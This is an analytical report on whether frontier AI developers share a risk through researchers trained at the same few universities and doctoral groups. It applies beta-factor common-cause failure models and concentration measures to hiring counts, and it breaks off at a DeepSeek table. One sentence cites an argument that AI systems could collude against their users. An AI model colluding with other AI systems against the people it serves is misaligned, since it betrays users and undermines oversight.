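# The concentration of frontier AI researchers' doctoral training in a few universities and research groups

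## What has to be shown before shared training counts as a shared risk

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, train AI models at or near the highest current capability. They compete for customers, money and staff, and outsiders tend to treat them as separate sources of AI. But many of their researchers took doctorates at a small set of universities, and some researchers at rival companies had the same advisor, the professor who formally supervises a doctoral thesis. A doctoral group is a professor and the doctoral students they supervise.

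If researchers at several companies learned the same habits from the same teachers, the companies might overlook the same problems, and their AI systems might fail in the same way. This worry comes from the engineering idea of a common-mode input, which is something that several supposedly independent developers share and that can cause the same fault in all of them. Doctoral training is a less obvious candidate than training data, chips or published methods, and the case for it depends on several separate claims all being true.

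### How a doctorate in machine learning works

A doctorate in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, is an apprenticeship in research. In the United States it usually takes five or six years. It starts with an application to a university department, and competition is stiff. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers computing departments in the United States and Canada. The departments that answered reported 47,267 doctoral applications and 5,955 offers, according to the Computing Research Association, or about one offer for every eight applications. (Most candidates apply to several places, so a candidate's own odds are better than that.)

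In some departments, professors pick their own students at admission; in others, students arrive first and find an advisor during the first year or so. Either way, students and professors choose each other. Students look for someone whose work they already admire, and professors look for promise as they understand it. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) describes this matching as a complex process. Such matching makes the effects of training hard to measure, because two students of one professor may have thought alike before either met the professor. A similarity that existed before the training is a selection effect.

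Students then take courses and sit a qualifying exam, which 2,400 students passed at the 93 departments that reported a figure for 2025. After that they mostly do research. In weekly meetings and comments on drafts, they learn important lessons that no syllabus covers, such as which problems deserve a year of work, which older method a new one has to beat, and how many repeated runs it takes before an improvement counts as real. Even neighboring groups may teach different views on whether a higher score on a standard test settles an argument or has to be explained first. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* uses the phrase "research taste" for something of this sort, and lists it with networks and prestige among the things senior advisors can pass on. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) describes an exchange in which the professor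 gets more research done by delegating it and gains a wider network of influence, while the student gets skills and support.

By the time a student defends a thesis, a company may already know them from an internship, a conference or a former member of the same research group. Among new US computing doctorates whose employment the departments knew, 61.7% went to industry and 32.2% to academia, but the departments had lost track of more than a quarter of their graduates. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) gives an industry share of 70% for graduates with AI-relevant doctorates in 2023. Neither source's figures show how many joined a frontier developer. Some researchers at those companies have no doctorate, so even complete data on doctoral training would leave them out.

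### Why several developers might be safer than one

When there are several AI developers, a hospital whose AI system breaks down can switch to a competitor's, a company can use one developer's model to check another's work, and one laboratory's tests may find a flaw that another missed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when a few models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, a single vulnerability can cause failures in all of those sectors at once. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that collusion between AI systems against their users tends to get harder as the systems differ more in knowledge, situation and role.

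A backup system helps only if its faults differ from those of the system it replaces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that even "ostensibly independent models" may share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests this may be because developers use largely overlapping data and train models on text generated by other models.

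*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions and took the majority answer. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models can therefore share faults that cancel the benefit of consulting several of them. The experiment does not show where those faults came from, so it is not evidence about doctoral training.

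Variety is also not good in itself. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines the objections to making every decision of a certain type with one algorithm, and warns against accepting them on the basis of a quick analogy with agriculture. It casts doubt on the claim that a single algorithm raises the risk of the same people being shut out everywhere. It gives more weight to the objection that one algorithm carries less information than many. That objection applies here, because a second developer is useful as a safeguard to the extent that its people notice what the first developer's people miss.

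### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to put numbers on this. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit K. N. Fleming with introducing the beta-factor model in 1975, and call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. Suppose each of two systems fails on a given occasion with probability p. Suppose also that a fraction β of each system's failures has a shared cause, and that the shared cause always takes down both. Then

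P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The left-hand term is the probability that one occurrence of the shared cause produces both failures, and the squared term is the probability that two separate failures coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.001 and coincidence contributes 0.000081, for a total of about 0.0011, compared with 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 under full independence. A shared cause behind one failure in ten therefore makes a double failure about eleven times as likely and accounts for over 90% of double failures.

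The same arithmetic extends to a third system, with a cube in place of the square:

| β | Two systems both fail | Three systems all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 0.4 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A third developer cuts the risk a hundredfold if failures are independent, but by less than a tenth if β = 0.1. Because p is small, even a β of 0.01 is enough to double the chance that both systems fail. At β = 1, the second system is in effect a copy of the first. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting errors, credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising that extreme in 2021, showing that institutions that all use one model make perfectly correlated errors.

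The β of 0.1 is only an illustration. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, that gives values between 0.01 and 0.1 for sensors and between 0.005 and 0.05 for the logic units that process their signals. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites an older hardware study with some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. AI has no comparable range. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the lack of established methods for modelling single points of failure in AI as a key evidence gap, so any β quoted for frontier developers is a guess.

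Littlewood also questions whether β stays constant as systems improve. Ordinary testing might remove the faults peculiar to one system and leave the common ones in place, in which case β rises as p falls. He found little hard evidence either way, but there is now some for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong, and found that more accurate models agreed more often on the wrong answer. This may be partly because the questions that better models still get wrong are the trickiest ones. Still, it is a reason not to assume that shared faults will shrink as fast as other faults.

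Independence is also the wrong baseline for judging the effect of shared training. Littlewood sets out a model, due to Eckhardt and Lee, in which some inputs are harder than others for every programmer. A flight-control program, for example, has more trouble landing in severe wind shear than flying level in calm air. If one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too, even if the two programming teams never communicated. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with separately written programs found faults common to many versions. Two AI developers whose staff had no teacher in common would therefore still fail together more often than p² predicts, and it would be a mistake to attribute the whole excess to shared training.

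Suppose training accounts for a tenth of the shared-cause failures, and data, hardware and published methods account for the rest. Removing that tenth would lower β from 0.1 to 0.09 and the chance of a double failure from 0.00108 to 0.00098. That reduction is modest next to the gap between 0.0011 and 0.0001, the comparison that makes the worry sound urgent.

Engineers already count training when they estimate β. Rausand and Lundteigen reproduce a checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987, in which an assessor grades eight features of a plant, adds up the points and divides by 50,000 to get β. Moving training from the worst grade to the best lowers β by about 0.03, out of a maximum of 0.30. This gives some support for treating shared doctoral training as a shared risk, but only weak support, because the checklist grades the training of the people who operate the equipment, which is very different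 from a designer's doctorate, and the points rest on expert judgement.

### Four claims, each with its own evidence

Rausand and Lundteigen split a shared cause into two parts. The root cause is the basic fault that somebody would have to correct. The coupling factor is what the systems have in common that exposes them all to that fault; "same design" and "same procedures" are standard examples. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, apply the idea to software by looking for attributes of redundant programs that could make them fail together. A shared doctoral group is at most a coupling factor, so it does harm only in combination with a root cause, such as a mistaken belief that passing a certain kind of test makes a model safe.

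For doctoral training to be a common-mode input of any importance, four claims have to hold:

1. Concentration: a few universities or doctoral groups train a large share of the researchers at frontier developers.
2. Overlap: rival developers draw on the same ones.
3. Persistence: the training changes how people work, and the change lasts after they leave.
4. Transmission: the lasting change reaches the AI systems and affects how they fail.

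Concentration can be measured by counting degrees and comparing the result with what would be expected if developers hired at random from all qualified graduates. High concentration does not imply overlap between developers in where their researchers trained. Suppose two developers are the same size, and one hires only from Stanford while the other hires only from Tsinghua. Concentration is extreme because two schools supply everybody, yet no researcher at either company shares a school with anyone at the other. If both developers instead hired evenly from the same ten schools, concentration would be far lower, but two researchers drawn at random, one from each company, would have a one in ten chance of sharing a school. Concentration is also not strictly necessary for overlap, because one research group could place a single influential graduate with each rival while degrees in general came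 from many schools.

Showing that the effects of shared training persist requires evidence that follows people over time and separates what they learned from how they were selected. If one professor's students still favour the same methods ten years later, the professor may have taught them to, or they may have applied because they already favoured those methods.

The hardest claim to support is transmission, the idea that habits from graduate school carry through into AI models. Large teams with varied backgrounds build these models under commercial pressure, and they check their work through internal reviews and measured results. Any of these conditions can eliminate a habit that a researcher brought from graduate school. Showing that one survives requires tracing a particular method or assumption from a doctoral group into two rival systems and then connecting it to a fault they share,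 which even complete hiring records cannot do.

### A university is not a doctoral group

Much of the available data names a researcher's university but not their advisor, and two researchers can share a university without sharing an advisor. The median programme tracked by the Computing Research Association awards about 0.45 doctorates a year per tenure-track professor. At that rate, a department with forty professors would produce 180 doctorates in a decade. If the professors supervised equal numbers, two graduates picked at random would have the same advisor about 2% of the time. If five popular professors supervised half of all the students, the figure would still be about 5%.

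Two rival labs can both employ many graduates of one university and have almost no doctoral advisors in common. Professors also move between universities, so researchers who had the same advisor can hold degrees from different places and may never have met.

Universities and doctoral groups also influence students in different ways. A university might do so through admissions, required courses and the prevailing views in a department, while a doctoral group does so through years of close criticism from one advisor. Evidence that Stanford graduates are common at every frontier developer supports a claim about Stanford, but it does not show that the developers share a particular advisor's research taste. Similarly, finding one advisor's former students at three companies does not show that the companies' staffs as a whole come from few schools.

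### What "deeper" could mean

People who worry about shared doctoral training sometimes call it a deeper common influence than the later movement of staff between companies. "Deeper" can mean at least four things here, and doctoral training may be deeper in only some of these senses.

Most researchers with doctorates trained before they worked on frontier AI, almost by definition. Little follows from this about shared risk, because an early influence can wear off.

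Researchers carry details of how to train a model from one employer to the next, but those details may be out of date within a year. Their sense of what counts as good evidence could last a whole career, or it could give way within months to the standards of a new employer. The only way to find out is to observe the same people before and after a move.

"Deeper" can also mean more widely shared, and a professor usually trains far fewer people than a large company employs. At the median rate of 0.45 graduates a year, a professor graduates about nine doctoral students in twenty years. Prominent machine-learning groups may well be larger, but researchers leaving a company that employs a thousand of them can join all of its rivals in a single year.

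The remaining sense is harder to notice or remove. Hidden links occur among AI systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. A doctoral link is easier to find, because the advisor's name is usually on the thesis. Researchers may still not notice an assumption they all learned at the same age and no longer think of as an assumption. A company cannot undo its employees' education, but it can have people who trained elsewhere check their work and require those people to use different methods. Littlewood shows that when designers force such differences, joint failures can in theory become rarer than they would be if the failures were independent.

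## Counting degrees and calculating how concentrated they are

Measuring the share of frontier researchers trained at a few universities requires deciding whom to count, which of their degrees to use, how to treat people with several degrees, and what total to divide by. The result depends heavily on these choices. For one set of published counts for OpenAI, changing only the total can make the company appear to hire from about 20 schools or from as many as 110.

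The effective number of schools puts such counts on one scale. Write p_s for the share of a company's people who trained at school s. Square each share, add up the squares and divide one by the result:

effective number of schools = 1 / Σ p_s²

Adding up the squares of each school's share of a company's researchers measures how concentrated their training is, and dividing 1 by that sum gives the effective number of schools. If ten schools each supply a tenth of the researchers, the sum is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and the effective number is ten. If one school supplies half and five others supply a tenth each, the sum is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 and the effective number is about 3.3, even though six schools are on the list. Economists apply the same sum to firms' market shares and call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The sum is also the chance that two researchers drawn at random from the company trained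 at the same school. It can't be larger than the largest single share, so a source that publishes only the top of a ranking still gives an upper limit on the sum.

### Conference authors

Much of the data on where AI researchers studied comes from NeurIPS, a leading annual machine-learning conference that rejects about three papers in four. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, drew random samples of NeurIPS papers and looked up all their authors. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports samples of 175 papers with 675 authors for 2019 and 186 papers with 867 authors for 2022. The staff recorded each author's undergraduate university, graduate university and current employer from LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and other public sources. For 2022 they also looked up all 955 authors of the 190 papers given as talks, as a stand-in for the top 2% of the field.

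MacroPolo has since closed. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) repeated its method on a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors, and used AI and manual search to find out where those authors studied.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
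| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |

The employment figures for 2019 and 2022 come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), the 47% from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), and the 2025 column from The Economist. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of authors with a first degree from the United States fell from about 20% to 12%.

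A country can have a large share of the authors even if none of its schools does. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nine of the ten most common undergraduate universities in the 2025 sample were Chinese, with Tsinghua first. But only 4% of the authors in The Economist's count had graduated from Tsinghua, and 1% from MIT, the leading American school. Since no school had more than 4%, the sum of squares is at most 0.04 and the effective number of schools is at least 25. The effective number of countries is less than four, because China and the United States alone contribute 0.27 to the sum. MacroPolo (2019) had already noticed Chinese authors spreading out from Tsinghua and Peking University to places such as Nanjing, Wuhan and Dalian, so China's share of the field could grow while any one Chinese school's importance shrank.

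The samples are also too small to estimate a single school's share precisely. MacroPolo reports a margin of error of 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, which matches the number of papers in the sample, not the number of authors. Using papers is cautious because co-authors often work in the same group and may well have the same degrees, so five authors of one paper provide less information than five authors of five papers. In the worst case, where each paper's authors all went to the same school, a school with a true share of 4% could have had a measured share of anywhere from about 1% to 7% in the 2019 sample. With 600 papers the range narrows to roughly 2.5% to 5.5%, which is enough to put Tsinghua ahead of MIT but not to rank schools that differ by half a point. A researcher with five accepted papers is also about five times as likely to enter the sample as a researcher with one, so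 all these figures overrepresent the schools of prolific authors.

For a study of frontier developers, though, the bigger problem is that a sample of authors leaves out researchers who do not publish. The Economist points out that America's leading researchers increasingly work in secretive frontier labs, while Chinese researchers often need conference papers for promotion, and a culture of open-source models may also encourage them to publish. A company that keeps its methods secret contributes few authors, however many researchers it employs. The people who do appear are often academics. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 authors from the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and worked in the United States at the time. In 2025, 87 were still in the country, of whom 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

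The gap matters only if the missing researchers trained at different places from the ones who publish, and there are signs that they did. MIT had the highest share of any American school in the 2025 sample, at 1%, so Stanford's share was at most about 1%. Among OpenAI's staff, Stanford's share is around 6%, as the count below shows. Part of the difference arises because one count includes any degree and the other only first degrees, but it would still be risky to assume that conference authors are representative of OpenAI's staff.

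It is easy to mistake a ranking of employers for a ranking of schools. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Tsinghua was the most common affiliation among authors at NeurIPS 2025, with Google second, but affiliation means where the authors worked or studied when they wrote the paper. MacroPolo's list of top institutions also uses current affiliations, dividing a value of one per paper among the authors and crediting their institutions. It is also easy to assume that the employers are all companies. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* repeats the 59% for 2019 as the share working in "U.S. companies", but the figure covers American universities too.

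A website called MacroPolo Archive now offers a "Version 3.0" of the tracker, but its numbers are too unreliable to use. The page, *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, has no named authors. It is presented as covering every author at three large conferences, yet it lists far fewer researchers than papers, which is hard to believe when most papers have several authors. It also contradicts The Economist on whether most researchers educated in China stay there, and the site's front page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, on how many were educated in China.

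### Named contributors and whole companies

Developers sometimes publish lists of the people who worked on a model. These cover frontier researchers more closely than a list drawn from a conference, but they still need cleaning. The Economist has checked contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1 for Chinese and foreign degrees, but the GPT-5 list includes marketing, design and leadership staff. Companies also decide whom to credit, so differences in length between their lists may reflect different crediting practices.

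Counting everyone who works at a company avoids that problem but creates a worse one, since most staff at a large AI company are not researchers. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) tests six ways of identifying machine-learning researchers from professional profiles. The six methods gave counts of 175, 391, 397, 454, 671 and 845 for OpenAI, where LinkedIn then listed roughly 6,500 people. The paper's final estimate of 96 is lower than all six. For Google DeepMind, which also had roughly 6,500 listed staff, the methods gave counts between 801 and 1,900.

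Even the highest of these estimates puts researchers at about one in eight of OpenAI's listed staff. A count of all employees therefore mostly covers engineers, salespeople, lawyers and managers, and provides almost no evidence about where the researchers trained. The company's total would change little whether all of the researchers came from Stanford or none did.

### Which degree

Yang Zhilin earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and founded Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang use his career to illustrate how closely the American and Chinese research communities are connected. His career also illustrates a problem in assigning researchers to universities. Yang counts toward Tsinghua if the measure is first degrees, Carnegie Mellon if it is highest degrees, and both if it is any degree.

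The headline figures from MacroPolo and The Economist use first degrees as a rough indication of where people come from. This suits a study of migration but is nearly useless for a study of doctoral training, because it would count Yang under Tsinghua and ignore his years in a research group in Pittsburgh.

MacroPolo also coded each author's graduate school, using the highest degree that the author had earned or was still pursuing. This comes much closer to measuring doctoral training, but it counts a master's degree the same as a doctorate, although a master's may involve only a year of courses and little or no advising. It also counts first-year doctoral students the same as graduates, although they have had little time to absorb anyone's research taste. MacroPolo's published charts show this information only by country, but the underlying file should contain every author's university,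 and anyone who obtained it could count graduate schools directly.

People with several degrees also complicate the arithmetic. In an invented team of ten researchers, four have first degrees from Tsinghua and doctorates from Stanford, two have both degrees from Stanford, two have first degrees from Berkeley and doctorates from MIT, and two have both degrees from Toronto.

| Rule | Largest share | Sum of squares | Effective number of schools |
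|---|---|---|---|
| First degree only | Tsinghua, 40% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Doctorate only | Stanford, 60% | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| Each person split equally between their degrees | Stanford, 40% | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| Each person counted in full at every school | Stanford, 60% | 0.64 | 1.6 |

The bottom row is wrong because its shares add up to 160%, so the sum of their squares is no longer the chance that two people have a school in common. That chance is 0.44 for this team, but the calculation gives 0.64 because it counts two people who both went from Tsinghua to Stanford as two matches. This mistake is easy to make with published rankings, which tend to list "employees who attended" each school. For doctoral training, it makes sense to count only the doctorate and to report people without one separately. OpenAI, for example, has hired researchers straight out of high school, according to the Council of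 Economic Advisers.

How a count handles university names can matter as much as how it handles degrees. *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* (Sánchez Baquedano, 2025) uses figures from the data company Harmonic and puts Stanford and the "University of California" at the top. The University of California has ten campuses with separate admissions and faculties. In a count from a software vendor's blog post (Mortensen, 2024), Stanford leads with 192 OpenAI employees, Berkeley follows with 167, and UCLA has 62. Merging Berkeley and UCLA gives the University of California 229 and puts it ahead of Stanford, even though a doctoral student at UCLA may never meet a Berkeley professor.

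### Which total to divide by

Mortensen's post also shows how much the results depend on the total number of employees. It gives Stanford's 192 as 13.0% of employees, which implies a total of about 1,480. But a table of job functions in the same post gives 119 people as 3.4%, which implies about 3,500. Perhaps the smaller total leaves out people whose profiles list no school. With the smaller total, the fifteen universities in the post supply about 70% of staff, and the effective number of schools is between 18 and 21. With the larger total, they supply about 29%, and the effective number is between 66 and 113. A vendor's blog post is weak evidence about OpenAI, but any count whose numerator and denominator come from different places can have the same problem.

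Estimates of OpenAI's size in 2026 vary almost as much. Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*, a summary of a Business Insider article, puts it at more than 4,000 employees early in the year. *How much technical talent is there?* uses the LinkedIn figure of 6,500. By July, TrueUp, a website that tracks technology companies, listed 7,000, up 90% in twelve months. Part of the difference is real growth, and part may come from outdated profiles of contractors or former staff.

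The result also depends on how an analyst handles people whose school is unknown. Keeping them in the total without assigning them to a school is equivalent to assuming that none of them shared a school with anyone, which makes concentration look lower than it is. If the analyst drops them, the result holds for the whole company only if their schools are distributed like everyone else's. The analyst can report both figures by adding one line.

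Some rankings, such as Resume Genius's, measure the share of each school's alumni who have worked at a group of large technology and AI companies. Carnegie Mellon comes first with 6.88%, and Stanford is fourth with 3.12%. This is useful to an applicant choosing a college, but it doesn't measure how much of a company's staff came from Carnegie Mellon, because a small school can send a large share of its graduates to a company and still supply very few of the company's employees.

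### A worked example for OpenAI

The most widely quoted count for a frontier developer appeared in early 2026 in Business Insider's *New ranking*, which describes a chart built on data from Workforce.ai, a company that tracks online professional profiles. Stanford came first with 230 employees, followed by Berkeley with 151, MIT with 100, and then Carnegie Mellon. The top three made up just over 13% of the total, which implies a total of about 3,600. Business Insider cautions that the chart is "not a full picture" of the workforce but treats it as a sign that frontier labs draw heavily on a small group of research universities.

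The count covers all staff and all degrees, not just researchers' doctorates. A salesperson's undergraduate degree from Stanford counts as much as a doctorate in machine learning. The 230 Stanford graduates alone exceed the lowest of the six estimates of how many machine-learning researchers OpenAI employs.

Three counts and a total are still enough to set limits on the concentration. With a total of 3,600, the shares are 6.4%, 4.2% and 2.8%. Their squares are about 0.0041, 0.0018 and 0.0008, which add up to 0.0066. The schools of the other 3,119 people are unknown.

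If the other 3,119 people all went to different schools, each would contribute (1/3,600)². Together they would add about 0.0002, bringing the sum to about 0.007. MIT is third with 100 people, so no lower-ranked school can have more than 100. The most concentrated arrangement therefore has 31 schools with 100 people each and one with the remaining 19, which adds 0.0239 and brings the sum to about 0.031.

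The effective number of schools therefore lies between about 32 and 146, and two employees picked at random have a 0.7% to 3.1% chance of sharing a school. The company draws its staff from far more than a handful of universities. Three schools supply 13% of employees, and the other 87%, a figure quoted less often, come from the rest.

The upper limit assumes that each employee appears under one school. If the chart lists people under every school they attended, and the average is one and a half schools each, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of about 4.4% instead of 3.1%. The limits also depend on the total:

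| Total staff | Stanford, Berkeley and MIT together | Effective number of schools is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 13.4% | 32 |
| 4,000 | 12.0% | 36 |
| 6,500 | 7.4% | 61 |
| 7,000 | 6.9% | 66 |

The row for 7,000 is there as a warning. It divides a count from early 2026 by a headcount from July, which assumes that none of the people hired in between had gone to Stanford, Berkeley or MIT. The total of 3,600 that the chart implies is the only denominator that certainly matches the numerators.

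These limits can't be assumed to hold for researchers alone. A research staff of 400 with 120 Stanford doctorates would be well within the published count for the whole company, but its Stanford share would be 30% and its effective number of schools would be at most 11.

### What exists for particular universities

Berkeley, Stanford, Toronto, Montreal, Oxford and Tsinghua come up often in discussions of where AI researchers trained. The counts above cover these six universities very unevenly, as the table shows. The table also includes MIT for comparison.

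| University | OpenAI staff, early 2026 | OpenAI staff, late 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 authors, first degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 230 | 192 | at most about 1% |
| Berkeley | 151 | 167 | at most about 1% |
| MIT | 100 | 107 | 1% |
| Oxford | no figure | 40 | no figure |
| Tsinghua | no figure | 32 or fewer | 4% |
| Toronto | no figure | 32 or fewer | no figure |
| Montreal | no figure | 32 or fewer | no figure |

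The late-2024 column comes from Mortensen's list of fifteen universities, which ends with Columbia at 32. Tsinghua, Toronto and Montreal are not on the list, so each can have at most 32. None of these sources gives the number of researchers at OpenAI or any other frontier developer who hold a doctorate from any of the seven universities.

Between the two dates, Berkeley's count fell from 167 to 151 and MIT's from 107 to 100, while the company was growing quickly. A difference in how the two sources count is a much more likely explanation than graduates of both schools leaving faster than new ones arrived. Comparing the two sources is therefore not a reliable way to measure a trend.

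The sources also disagree about foreign universities. Oxford is tenth in Mortensen's list, and Business Insider mentions a few international institutions with notable numbers, but the top ten described by Sánchez Baquedano are all American. The gap in the data is awkward for Toronto and Montreal, because both have been important centers of neural network research for decades. A few very influential graduates from one university make little difference to a headcount of several thousand employees.

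### Overlap between two companies

Everything so far concerns one company at a time. The question about shared risk concerns rivals, and it needs a different sum. Let p_s be the share of one developer's researchers who trained at school s, and q_s the share of the other's. The overlap probability is the chance that one researcher drawn at random from each company trained at the same school:

overlap probability = Σ p_s × q_s

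Here is an invented example with three schools. Each company's remaining researchers earned their doctorates at schools where no one from the other company did.

| School | Developer A | Developer B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 10% | 4% | 0.0040 |
| Berkeley | 6% | 10% | 0.0060 |
| MIT | 4% | 6% | 0.0024 |
| Total | 20% | 20% | 0.0124 |

The same three schools trained a fifth of each company's researchers, but a randomly chosen researcher from one company and one from the other share a school only 1.2% of the time. If Developer B's Stanford and Berkeley shares were swapped, that probability would rise to 1.48%. The same formula works for advisors, with doctoral groups in place of schools.

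No published count gives school shares for OpenAI and a rival on the same terms, so nobody can calculate their overlap probability from the sources above. Sánchez Baquedano observes that some founders and early staff of OpenAI and Anthropic have ties to the same universities, which is a good reason to look for overlap but doesn't measure it. The overlap probability can't exceed the largest school share at either company, however. Stanford has the largest share at OpenAI, 6.4% in the count of all staff, so the overlap with any rival could be at most 6.4%, even if the rival hired only from Stanford. If the rival's staff were no more concentrated than the upper limit for OpenAI, the overlap could be at most 3.1%.

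Two companies can have many connections even when the overlap probability is small. If each has 400 researchers, there are 160,000 possible pairs between them, and at 1% about 1,600 of those pairs share a school. Even with two teams of ten, an overlap probability of 1% means a chance of about 63% that somebody on one team shares a school with somebody on the other. The overlap probability is the right measure for an assessor concerned that a typical researcher at one company thinks like a typical researcher at another. But because it averages over all pairs, it may miss the problem altogether if one influential person on each side could be enough to spread a mistake between the companies.

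### A baseline to compare with

Some overlap would occur even if nobody favored any school. If school s produces a share b_s of all qualified graduates, and two developers hire from those graduates at random, their expected overlap probability is Σ b_s². The shares and the sum of their squares serve as the baseline.

American universities awarded 2,595 doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Top 20 doctorate-granting institutions ranked by total number of research doctorate recipients*. MIT awarded 85, Illinois 80, Carnegie Mellon 77, Stanford 55 and Berkeley 44. The top twenty together awarded 948, and no other school awarded more than 27. The method from the OpenAI example gives a sum of squares between 0.0078 and 0.0141, and an effective number of schools between about 71 and 129.

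That range falls within the range of 32 to 146 for OpenAI's staff, so these numbers alone are not enough to show that OpenAI's whole workforce is more concentrated by school than a random selection of American computing doctorates.

The signal is clearer for individual schools. Stanford's share of OpenAI's staff is 6.4%, about three times its 2.1% share of computing doctorates. Berkeley's share is also higher among staff, at 4.2% against 1.7%, while MIT's is slightly lower, at 2.8% against 3.3%. This comparison is weak evidence because the staff figures cover all employees and all degrees, while the baseline covers only doctorates. But location could explain the pattern, since Stanford and Berkeley are a short drive from OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and MIT is across the country. If it does, location probably affects salespeople and lawyers at least as much as it affects researchers.

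In the invented example of two developers, Stanford, Berkeley and MIT contributed 0.0124 to the overlap probability. If both developers hired at random from the 2024 computing doctorates, those schools would contribute 0.0018. The overlap from the three schools is therefore about seven times what random hiring would produce, which is a much more useful result than "20% of both companies went to three universities".

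Who counts as a qualified graduate is open to argument. Many researchers in machine learning took their doctorates in electrical engineering, mathematics or physics, and widening the pool changes the baseline:

| US doctorates awarded in 2024 | Total | Stanford | Berkeley | MIT | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 2,595 | 2.1% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Computing, engineering and mathematics | 15,143 | 1.9% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 5.9% |
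| The same, with physical sciences | 20,510 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 5.7% |

The difference is modest, but narrowing the pool to AI doctorates could change the result much more. Inside Higher Ed, citing the Computing Research Association's survey, reports that 28% of new North American computing doctorates in 2022–23 were in AI or machine learning. Applied to the 2024 total, that is about 730 people. If Stanford had the same proportion as everywhere else, its share of the narrower pool would still be 2.1%. If about 85% of its computing doctorates were in AI, its share would be 6.4%, and there would be no excess at OpenAI. The true share is probably between these two, and finding it would require a count of AI doctorates at each school.

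Department labels undercount doctorates relevant to AI. The Council of Economic Advisers found only 205 American doctorates labeled "Artificial intelligence" in 2022, against 1,484 labeled "Computer science", many of whose holders could do the same work. Under its broader definition, which includes engineering and other fields, public universities awarded 71% of AI-relevant doctorates. Sorting people by dissertation topic works better. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) does this for 491,896 people who earned American doctorates between 2000 and 2019, by matching their dissertations to a government list of critical technologies. AI was the second-largest area and the fastest growing, up from sixth in 2015. Grouping the AI dissertations by university would give a baseline specific to AI, but it would stop in 2019 and miss many recent hires.

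The baseline also has to cover the years in which the researchers graduated. American universities awarded 2,188 computing doctorates in 2022, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, so the 2024 total was 19% higher. Among 63 departments that the Computing Research Association has followed since 2020, the number of computer-science doctorates rose by half in five years. For a developer whose researchers graduated between 2012 and 2025, the baseline should weight each year by the number of those researchers who graduated in it. It should also include other countries, because Toronto, Montreal, Oxford and Tsinghua have a share of zero in any American baseline, and a single Tsinghua graduate would make Tsinghua appear infinitely overrepresented.

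Adjusting for a baseline shows whether developers favor certain schools more than the supply of graduates would predict, but companies with no such preference can still have much of their training in common. If most of the world's qualified graduates came from five universities, two companies that hired at random would have a ratio of one but a high overlap, because their researchers would have learned from the same few faculties. An assessor can use the ratio to judge whether hiring policy could reduce the overlap, and the overlap probability to judge how much training the companies share.

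## Checking whether Chinese developers draw on a separate pool

American AI companies recruit the same graduates in the same few cities, so several of them probably employ people with Stanford doctorates. Chinese developers are a harder test of whether all frontier developers share one training pool. If their researchers also trained at Stanford, Berkeley or Toronto, the pool extends to China. If they trained elsewhere, at least some developers draw on a separate pool, and shared training would not explain a fault that appears in both Chinese and American systems.

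### DeepSeek's authors in a publication database

DeepSeek is the easiest Chinese developer to study because it publishes long author lists. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 researchers named on the company's five main papers in OpenAlex, a free catalog of research publications, and built career histories from the institutions printed on each researcher's papers. Their June 2026 follow-up for the Hoover Institution, *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, adds the papers on two newer models, V3.2 and V4.

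| DeepSeek authors | April 2025 | June 2026 |
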